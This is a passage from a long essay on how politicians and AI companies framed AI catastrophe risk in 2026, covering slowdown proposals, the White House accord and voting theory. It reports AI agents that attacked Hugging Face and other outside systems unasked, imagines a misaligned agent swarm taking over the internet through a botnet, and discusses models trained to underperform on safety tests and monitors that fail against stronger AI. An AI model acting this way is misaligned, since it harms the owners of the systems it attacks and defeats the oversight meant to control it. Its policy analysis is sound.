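The American argument about slowing down began inside the companies before Coxon left. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) on 6 September quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed "for much longer" and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

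Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, was much blunter on 8 September, accusing the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said many people in the industry choose more measured words in public than in private. If he is right, the moderate tone of company statements is poor evidence of what their employees expect.

Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. "We have sought a middle way," he wrote, a centrist framing as explicit as any minister's that year. He then argued that the middle way had become too fast, and that companies must improve their models more slowly.

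Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, where a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike most warnings of catastrophe, this forecast has a timeframe and a mechanism, although the phrase "could be capable of" means it would not necessarily be wrong if no such attack happened.

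His plan had three steps, and only Anthropic could take the first by itself:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
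3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, also asked for a national law that would require testing of the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones.

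Critics looked for a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making a case to concentrate power "with Anthropic". Trump argued the opposite, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The two objections can't both be right, since rules that bankrupted Anthropic would not also let it dominate the market, and neither bears on whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a better objection. He agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, a question that remains even if all of Amodei's predictions are correct.

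Trump at first responded fairly mildly, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, published on 13 September. The next day he posted that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also told a technology conference by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

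Trump rejected the warnings outright and did not claim a middle position between people who worried too much and people who worried too little. He put the warnings on the same list as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and his adviser David Sacks had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. A supporter who accepts this account can dismiss the warnings because of who is spreading them, without considering how an AI system might escape control. But the account fitted the facts of that week badly, because the people asking for restraint included Musk and the heads of two companies that stood to lose money from a slowdown.

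### What the administration had already done

Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Read literally, this is a concession that AI needs some control. As an example, he wrote that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the government gained leverage over AI companies that summer. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at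 the government's request. Companies may not regard such requests as voluntary after seeing a competitor lose its best models for nineteen days.

The use of export controls fits a fear of misuse better than a fear of losing control, because governments use them mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals and criminals. None of this proves that officials privately believed in an AI takeover. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, so it is hard for outsiders to know what officials are testing for. But the power to take a model off the market is useful against either danger, and it is close to what Heck asked Congress to write into law in September. Britain's prime minister accepted the warning about loss of control in November but announced no such power.

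Policy towards China showed a similar gap. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Days later Trump played down cooperation with China, asking reporters, "Why would I want to do anything?"

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump promised that he would "never stifle" AI and that his government would not support calls for guardrails. Later that day he announced a voluntary accord with six companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at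 stake if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

Mascellino (2026) describes the accord's four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure models do not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that these controls work, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems. The signatories also wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

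The arrangement resembles a financial audit, in which an accountant checks a company's books against standards the profession has spent more than a century developing. The arrangement's main weakness is that nobody has comparable standards for alignment, and the accord left the companies to develop them in regular meetings. An outside auditor could therefore confirm that a company had run every test it promised without learning whether the model was safe. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute raised a similar doubt about safety techniques in their November letter.

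Other events on 29 September also weakened the case for self-policing. While Altman was speaking at an OpenAI event, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026) recounts this alongside the signing in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In OpenAI's favour, it had halted the release of a new model the day before over safety concerns.

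Trump had gone from calling an AI takeover a hoax to signing a document in which companies promised to monitor alignment. These positions are compatible, since someone can believe that AI agents will break into computers, as they had that summer, and still think that human extinction is nonsense. On that reading, Trump accepted the part of the warning that an auditor could inspect and rejected the rest in his posts. A less flattering explanation is that Trump gave up nothing by signing the accord and gained an answer for worried voters.

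Trump also signed an executive order the same day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, warn that the accord uses the term to refer broadly to AI. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence mean something far narrower. In official usage, the term now also covers America.gov, the chatbot that Trump unveiled that morning to help people find government services. He seems to have chosen the term because it sounds grand, but the change has made a demand to prohibit superintelligence harder to state clearly in Washington.

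Reactions to the agreement depended on what people thought it should lead to. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the agreement only "a start". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said it was meant to balance room for innovation with regulation, as a centrist politician would have described it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the dangers.

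The measures were also close to what more moderate-sounding leaders have proposed. Burnham's November guardrails were just as voluntary and also relied on outside checks, even though one leader had called the danger a hoax and the other had called it a tipping point.

### Company heads in the middle

Trump made no claim to the middle, so company executives could occupy it, as Amodei had been doing for some time. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on an essay Amodei published in January 2026, links to a summary with three million views as an example of how Amodei came across as the reasonable one between two extremes. Thezvi thought Amodei was trying to be helpful but was also narrowing the range of acceptable actions and putting down people who spoke more plainly.

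In that January essay, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, fundamentally untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he was asking for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Throughout the autumn he described himself as standing between two errors, while the policy he recommended moved much closer to the views of the people he had disagreed with in January.

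In the September essay, he explains why he rejected a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. That doesn't explain his position in January 2026, when models were already acting as agents. He attributes his change of mind since then to the acceleration that began in the summer and the Hugging Face break-in. Those are respectable reasons, but he was also writing in the week when a former employee accused his company of gambling with people's lives, and an outsider can't tell how much each of these influenced him.

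Other companies moved in the same direction. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and a discussion of whether the law should ban the most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft had not signed the White House accord, so it had no obligation to sound more demanding than Trump.

This makes the usual picture of the two poles hard to apply in the United States. The companies building AI were the obvious candidates for Narayan's "boomers", but by the autumn of 2026 the heads of several of them were asking for limits that the president was refusing. The companies had not joined the campaigners, who wanted more. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. People who share Coxon's view still see Amodei as racing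 to build a dangerous technology.

Amodei's care to distance himself from a pause helped him little with the president, because Trump's word "hoax" applied equally to a modest slowdown and a worldwide ban. It may have helped him with members of Congress or investors, but the events of September aren't enough to tell. They show that a warning can spread quickly from campaigners to chief executives even while the national leader is trying hard to discredit it.

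### The European Union, India and the names of the summits

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, six weeks before Rishi Sunak read it out in London. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, she promised to cut red tape for AI companies. That November the Commission proposed changes to the EU's digital rules, including the AI Act, which it described as simplification. The Commission also favours the word "trustworthy", which an expert group it appointed made the standard European term in 2019.

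The Commission can sound moderate without describing an opponent when it calls for simpler rules and trustworthy AI, because hardly anyone campaigns against either. Both terms are also broad. Postponing a safety duty can count as simplification, and a trustworthy system may be one that doesn't discriminate or one that won't resist being switched off. The Commission's technical documents are more specific. The 2025 code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models includes loss of control among the dangers that companies agree to assess when they sign it.

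India's government published its AI governance guidelines in November 2025. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which openly ranks the two instead of claiming to balance them. The guidelines list loss of control as a risk but recommend relying mainly on existing laws for now. "Deferred" is the closest of the four labels. India builds few of the most advanced models, so this order of priorities is easier to defend there than it would be in the United States, although an uncontrolled system built elsewhere could still do harm in India.

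India also hosted the fourth in the series of international summits that began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The second was the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The third was the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The New Delhi meeting, in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit. Unlike "safety", the words "action" and "impact" don't identify a problem and could describe a conference on almost any subject.

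The Canadian Press reports that warnings about a threat to humanity also largely faded from the headlines once the Trump administration took office and several countries, including Canada, began to focus on AI's economic benefits. The summit titles exaggerate the change somewhat, because each host picks a name that advertises its own priorities. Safe and trusted AI was still one of the seven themes at the New Delhi summit, and seven months later the extinction warning returned to the headlines without a summit to prompt it.

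The labels in the table below apply only to the words, so the policy column sometimes points the other way.

| Speaker | Poles described | Label | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon, June 2025 | Falling behind; development without limits | Narrowed | Privacy rules first, wider use of AI |
| Solomon, September 2026 | None | Deferred | Up to $300 million with Germany for LawZero |
| Trump, 14 September 2026 | None; a strong president against a "conspiracy" | Rejected | Voluntary testing, after forcing two models off the market in June |
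| Trump and six companies, 29 September 2026 | None | Narrowed | Voluntary controls and outside audits |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Not building AI; building it too fast | Adopted | Slower development, evaluators inside companies |
| European Commission, 2025 | Red tape; untrustworthy AI (both implied) | Narrowed in slogans, partly adopted in the code | Simpler rules, risk assessment for the largest models |
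| Indian government, November 2025 | Restraint; harmful AI (both implied) | Deferred | Guidelines and existing law |

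## When a middle policy is a sound answer to a disputed catastrophe

A middle policy can be the best response to a danger that experts dispute, but showing that takes an argument about its costs and the protection it offers, not about votes. Politicians have an electoral reason to stand in the middle whether or not the policy works. The usual explanation is the median voter theorem, which Duncan Black derived in 1948 and Anthony Downs built into a theory of party competition in 1957.

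### Why politicians move to the middle

Five voters might want policies at 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9 on the earlier scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a worldwide ban). Each votes for the party closer to their own position. The median voter is at 7, with two voters on either side. A party at 7 beats a party at either 5 or 8 by three votes to two, so two parties that only want to win will both move to 7.

That is well above the midpoint of the scale. If most voters want strict rules, the median voter theorem predicts that vote-seeking parties will offer them. A minister who takes a position halfway between "doomers" and "accelerationists" is midway between two groups of campaigners, which may not be where the median voter is.

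Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani state the theorem for a policy space with one dimension, two well-informed parties that care only about winning office, and voters with single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter has one favourite policy and likes others less the further they are from it.

Patrick Egan, in *Do Something Politics and Double Peaked Policy Preferences*, used specially designed national surveys to show that when many Americans think current policy handles a problem badly, they want the government to "do something" and prefer both the liberal and the conservative alternative to a moderate status quo. This preference is less common where people disagree about the goal, and more common after events that draw attention to the problem. Egan's finding isn't about AI, but a voter might similarly accept either a treaty to stop the race to superintelligence or an all-out national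 effort to win it, and like a voluntary code least.

In the Niskanen Center's *Moderate Voters Matter*, the political scientist Anthony Fowler estimates that about three-quarters of people give answers that fit a single left-right dimension. Views on AI risk may not fit it, though, since a Conservative peer and a Labour peer both pressed the British government about warnings of an AI catastrophe.

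Views on AI also combine several questions, such as how strict the rules should be and whether anyone should be free to download a powerful model. Once policies differ in more than one way, there may be no position that beats all the others. Suppose three voters rank three packages like this:

- The first prefers licensing to open models, and open models to a voluntary code.
- The second prefers open models to the code, and the code to licensing.
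- The third prefers the code to licensing, and licensing to open models.

Licensing beats open models by two votes to one, open models beat the code, and the code beats licensing. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. In the 1970s Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved that majority rule is generally unstable in this way when policies have several dimensions.

Even when the theorem's assumptions hold, the policy it predicts will win may not be the best one. Bernhardt and colleagues calculate that society can be better off when the parties' platforms differ somewhat.

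### The argument to moderation

The argument to moderation is the fallacy of treating a position as right because it lies between two others. If one friend says the last train leaves at ten and another says eleven, arriving at half past ten is a poor plan. It would miss a ten o'clock train, just as arriving at eleven would, and mean a half-hour wait for an eleven o'clock one. Someone who badly needs the train should arrive by ten, even if they think eleven is more likely.

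People discussing a middle way on AI often conflate averaging probabilities, choosing a moderate policy, and sounding moderate. An averaged probability is a belief about the danger, a policy is what the government does about it, and a tone is a way of presenting either.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates its own development, ending in catastrophe. Its 2026 proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, bases a drastic policy on averaging. Independent assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's work ends in human extinction or permanent loss of control. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require the company to keep it below a limit, for example 1 per cent a month. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this limit is enormously high compared with aviation,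 where US regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Even so, meeting it could force companies to slow down sharply.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject averaging opposing views of AI, though their own view sounds moderate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. Their newsletter of the same name suggests that readers looking for a moderate position may find that the essay already is one. It also warns that mixing their view with that of *AI 2027* risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because the two rest on different accounts of how technology affects society.

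### An illustrative example

In an invented example, one camp of experts puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 30 per cent. The simple average is 15.5 per cent. Another method averages the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are 1/99, or 0.0101, for the first camp and 30/70, or 0.4286, for the second. The square root of their product is 0.0658, which converts to a probability of about 6.2 per cent (0.0658/1.0658).

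The simple average of the two camps' estimates, 1 per cent and 30 per cent, is 15.5 per cent. It makes sense if one camp is right and nobody knows which. The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if both camps are making imprecise estimates of the same quantity, but neither method determines which policy to choose.

Suppose a catastrophe costs 100. If its probability is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of 100*p*. A strong policy costs 5 and cuts the risk by 60 per cent, so its total expected cost is 5 + 40*p*. A moderate policy costs 1.

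If the moderate policy cuts the risk by only 10 per cent, its total is 1 + 90*p*. That is less than 100*p* only when *p* is above 10 per cent, and less than 5 + 40*p* only when *p* is below 8 per cent. No probability meets both conditions, so the moderate policy never has the lowest total.

If the middle policy cuts the risk by 40 per cent, its total is 1 + 60*p*. This is the lowest total of the three options when *p* is between 2.5 and 20 per cent. Doing nothing has the lowest total below that range, and the strong policy has the lowest above it.

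| Chance of catastrophe | Do nothing | Moderate, 10% cut | Moderate, 40% cut | Strong, 60% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 6.2% | 6.2 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| 15.5% | 15.5 | 15.0 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| 30% | 30.0 | 28.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 |

If the only moderate policy available is the weak one, a simple average of the camps' beliefs favours the strong policy, and a geometric mean favours doing nothing. If the effective moderate policy is available, both averages favour it.

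The camps' positions stay the same throughout, so the case for the moderate policy depends on how protection grows with effort. The moderate policy costs a fifth as much as the strong one. It is the cheapest option at some probabilities of catastrophe only if it provides more than a fifth of the strong policy's protection, which means cutting the risk by more than 12 per cent.

How much protection a partial measure gives probably depends on the AI danger. Each hospital that repairs its software is harder to hack even if other hospitals do nothing, so a modest cybersecurity programme may provide a good share of the available protection. A slowdown that binds two leading companies may do little to prevent loss of control if four others carry on. These are guesses, but a minister who defends a middle policy should argue about them, and they hardly came up in the speeches of 2023 to 2026.

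The size of the loss matters too. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the effective moderate policy is the cheapest only between 0.25 and 2 per cent. Both averages then favour the strong policy, and even the sceptics' 1 per cent justifies the moderate one. (The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about extreme climate outcomes.)

Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations of this kind. They write that an insurer can price the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can be sure whether some policies would raise or lower the risk. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that forecasts of nuclear war are also judgements. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a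 nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and governments still prepare for one.

The objection works against anyone who claims to know that the risk is 6.2 per cent rather than 15.5. It is weaker against a policy that remains the best choice if the risk is anywhere from 2.5 to 20 per cent. But the width of that range depends on the figures for cost and protection, which are just as uncertain as the probabilities.

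### Reversibility

One good argument for a modest measure is that a government can usually undo it. If the danger turns out to be small, the government can repeal a reporting duty and lose little, but a ban may already have closed companies and scattered their staff. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor fear that drastic AI controls would permanently expand state power. Their own examples give this fear mixed support. The United States eventually rolled back its restrictions on encryption software, but terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped the FBI's surveillance grow.

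The same argument can support a much stronger policy. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out what the group thinks governments should do. In its plan, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the delay is meant to keep "the whole thing reversible". Even with the delay, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

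Some measures that look moderate cannot be undone. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote competition, including through openly released models, while being cautious and ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This counts against promoting open release, even though open release sounds much less drastic to most people than a treaty.

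### Waiting for evidence

Waiting has value when more evidence is coming. In the earlier example with the weak moderate policy, if a government gives each camp an even chance of being right, adopting the strong policy now has an expected cost of 11.2. If research will show next year which camp is right, the government can wait, then do nothing if the risk is 1 per cent, at a cost of 1, or adopt the strong policy if it is 30 per cent, at a cost of 17. Waiting therefore has a lower expected cost of 9.

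That assumes no catastrophe happens during the year and the strong policy works as well afterwards. If the delay means the policy cuts the risk by less than about 45 per cent, acting at once is cheaper. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute feared a worse case, in which clear evidence might arrive only after recursive self-improvement had begun.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather evidence faster by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI. They class catastrophic misalignment as "speculative", meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. The AI Futures Project reads this as suggesting that policymakers should set such risks aside, and compares it with early March 2020, when some commentators thought a global pandemic too speculative to worry about. The group admits that it chose an example in which the worriers were right, and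 mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as one in which they were wrong. Its underlying point, that being very unsure whether something is safe is a bad reason to act as if it were, doesn't depend on the pandemic example.

Preparation is a better middle policy than waiting. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments will need years to build the institutions to govern very powerful AI, so they have to start before it exists. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that slowing AI would be worth the downsides, but they warn that their preferred way of doing it will be impossible without work now. They want at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and more research on how rival countries could check each other's data centres. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world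 work on that problem.

Time to prepare may be short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They called for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

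This group's forecasts have changed a lot. In November 2025 three of its members gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can, later than they had said that spring. A year later, the group put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite these changes as evidence that such forecasts are poorly founded. But the latest error was in the dangerous direction, that of underestimating AI progress. Even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance that AI would speed up research this much by November 2026 had been less than 4 per cent.

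### Commitments triggered by test results

A conditional commitment, often called an "if-then" commitment, is a promise to take a specified action if a test gives a specified result. It lets people who disagree about the future agree on a policy, because a sceptic who expects AI never to reach that result also expects the promise to impose little burden.

Fist and colleagues recommend that CAISI write guidelines with such commitments, including thresholds for when AI that automates AI research becomes too risky. Crossing a threshold would "trigger consideration" of moving researchers and computing power towards safety work, defence and wider use of existing AI. A company could consider this and change nothing, so the guidelines would need to say what happens next.

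The AI Futures Project suggests a self-adjusting rule under which companies could use an AI system for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If AI systems can't improve their successors quickly, the rule has little effect on companies. If they can, the rule slows that improvement when it is most dangerous. The group thinks sceptics might accept the rule for that reason.

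The weaknesses of conditional commitments are mostly practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require testing by CAISI before a model's release. CAISI could not block the release, and a company could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline, so an understaffed agency would have little effect. The proposal also relies on the term "critical safety incident", which may be hard to define. Four years after a 2022 US law on cyberattacks, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

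A company could also train a model to do badly on a test so that it stays under the threshold. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks. That wouldn't solve the timing problem the British institute's directors raised. The threshold has to be low to trigger action early enough, but a low threshold will sometimes trigger action that turns out to be unnecessary, and sceptics will find it much harder to accept.

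### Resilience and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise between the two camps will work, because some measures that protect against one danger make another worse. Licensing and limits on open models might help contain a superintelligence, but they could also leave a few companies in control. A flaw in one widely used model would then affect everyone who relied on it, much as worms once spread among computers running Microsoft Windows. Releasing models openly spreads power more widely but might let out something nobody can control.

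"AI as Normal Technology" proposes resilience as the alternative, meaning the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. The paper calls three groups of measures "no regret" because they would help however AI develops. One protects institutions such as the free press, another builds expertise and transparency, and the third includes early warning, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The paper puts open models and competition among regulators in a fourth group, which would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control.

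In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI's economic effects will be slow but thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary regulation. They agree that an attacker needn't wait while organisations slowly adopt the technology, but reply that limits on who can have powerful AI would help for a few months at most, because rivals soon match the leading models. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, by contrast, makes a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

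Thompson's summary of their view includes an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining. People could regulate the mines after the accidents, but they may not get that chance if an AI system escapes control permanently. This is the main reason to doubt that resilience is enough.

The AI Futures Project supports this point with an analogy from espionage. Passwords and spam filters stop ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency must also ensure that its own agents are not working for the other side. Monitoring and access limits may contain an AI system of roughly human ability, and the group values the extra time they provide. It expects them to fail against a much more capable system, and if the defenders' own AI is also misaligned, no defence remains.

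Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have done little about resilience. By May 2026 the two had yet to see concrete federal action, even on measures both camps support. A programme that looks like the 40 per cent policy on paper may turn out to be the 10 per cent policy if nobody pays for it.

Some critics reject the premise that AI is a normal technology but keep much of the policy based on it. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects don't imply that AI is normal, but says Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions may still be right because attackers' abilities are growing and defenders' must keep up.

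The two camps have also looked for agreement directly. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* writers published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. It grew out of a workshop where some of them had tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near future. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They supported independent audits, opposed letting current AI run critical systems, and warned that rapid AI improvement inside a company would be dangerous if kept secret.

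The statement contains measures that each side supports for its own reasons. Because neither side gives anything up, it is a firmer basis for policy than a position halfway between them. However, it leaves out the measures on which the camps conflict, such as limits on open models or a pause.

Their dispute is largely about recursive self-improvement. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter in 2025, AI researchers were nowhere close to it. METR's estimate makes that claim hard to maintain, but Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that obstacles in the outside world would still limit what self-improving systems could do. They have also acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

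### When to defer to the middle of expert opinion

Relying on the middle of expert opinion is reasonable when many competent people estimate the same quantity from partly independent evidence and an outsider can't tell who is best. Their errors tend to cancel out. If two estimates have independent errors of similar size, averaging them halves the variance of the error. It also helps to have a track record showing whether the experts have judged such questions well before.

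Estimates of AI catastrophe meet these conditions poorly. Experts read many of the same papers and depend on the same companies for information, and none has a record of predicting human extinction. If their estimates fall into two clusters, the average can be a figure that nobody believes. That average isn't a consensus, though it may still be a sensible summary of an outsider's uncertainty.

The middle policy also has to match the middle of expert opinion. A panel chosen for its competence has a median view that a minister can't easily move, unlike the midpoint between two extremes.

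## Experiments on why middle options attract support

A policy between two extremes may win support whatever its merits, because people tend to pick the middle of a range. Researchers have shown this mostly with consumer goods, and have looked for similar effects with government programmes, charity appeals and protest groups.

### The compromise effect

Standard models of choice assume that adding an option can't make an existing one more popular. Someone who prefers fish to chicken, for example, should not switch to chicken because the restaurant also serves steak. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that people would break this rule when a new option turned an old one into a compromise. He argued that people who aren't sure what they want look for a reason to choose, and that they can justify a middle option as a compromise.

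Suppose a menu has options A and B, and someone adds C, which is more extreme than B. In the weaker form of the compromise effect, B gains on A:

P(B from A, B, C) ÷ P(A from A, B, C) > P(B from A, B) ÷ P(A from A, B)

In the stronger form, B's own share of the choices rises too. The difference matters in politics, as a hypothetical example shows, where A is a voluntary code for AI companies, B is compulsory licensing and C is a ban on superintelligence. When 100 voters are offered only the first two, 60 choose the code and 40 choose licensing, a ratio of licensing to code of 0.67. When the ban is added, 45 choose the code, 35 licensing and 20 the ban. The ratio rises to 0.78, so licensing has gained relative to the code, but it has five fewer supporters. This relative gain helps a campaigner for licensing only if the people who want a ban would settle for licensing. If 42 voters had instead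 chosen the code, 46 licensing and 12 the ban, licensing would also have gained supporters.

Simonson's first full study involved 372 students at three American universities, who chose between products that were each described by two numbers. One calculator had 16 functions and a 3 per cent chance of needing repair within two years. When both alternatives had more functions but broke down more often, 26 per cent of students chose it. When it was in the middle of the range, 48 per cent did. Across 11 such comparisons, a product's share of choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option, and nine of the differences were statistically significant. One mouthwash, however, did slightly worse in the middle, with 47 per cent of choices compared with 52 per cent when it was at one end of the range.

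In the experiment closest to politics, students read about three calculator batteries, one of which they could not buy, and chose between the other two. When the unavailable battery put the one with a 12-hour life and a 2 per cent chance of corrosion in the middle, 66 per cent chose it, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. This suggests that merely describing a ban that no parliament is going to pass could affect how people choose between a code and licensing.

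Simonson also expected middle options to appeal more to people who had to defend their choices to others, as politicians do. A pilot with 147 students supported this. In the larger study, telling students that their classmates would evaluate their choices barely changed the compromise effect, with an average difference of 2.6 points.

Herne (1997), in *Decoy alternatives in policy choices*, extended this research from consumer products to government policy. She found that people could reverse their preference between two programmes when she added a decoy, an option that makes one of the others look like a compromise or clearly superior. She described the programmes as sets of numbers on several dimensions, so the task was still more like comparing products than following a political argument. Herne (1999) later used gambles with real money, and decoys still affected people's choices, so the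 preference for compromise doesn't seem to arise only because the choices are hypothetical.

A more serious worry is that the compromise effect may depend on describing options with tidy numbers, and voters seldom see AI policies described that way. *The Limits of Attraction*, a marketing paper, raises this problem for the closely related attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly inferior version of it is added to the choices. The paper gives the example of a shopper buying a television, who looks at the pictures on the screens and never sees them scored as 7.3 or 8.8. It counts only five studies that had found the attraction effect with options that weren't highly stylised.

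### A hospital's fundraising appeal

In *The (Un)compromise Effect*, Ekström (2018) tested the idea outside the laboratory. He worked with a Chicago hospital that sent 63,494 people an appeal for money in 2016, about 80 per cent of them by email. The appeals differed only in the amounts they suggested, and every version included a blank for another amount. The counts of donors and gifts below are calculated from the percentages he reports.

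| Suggested amounts | Appeals sent | Donors | Gifts of exactly $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $50, $100 | 19,595 | 45 | 8 |
| $10, $50, $100, $250, $500 | 21,952 | 97 | 26 |
| $10, $500 | 21,947 | 99 | 27 |

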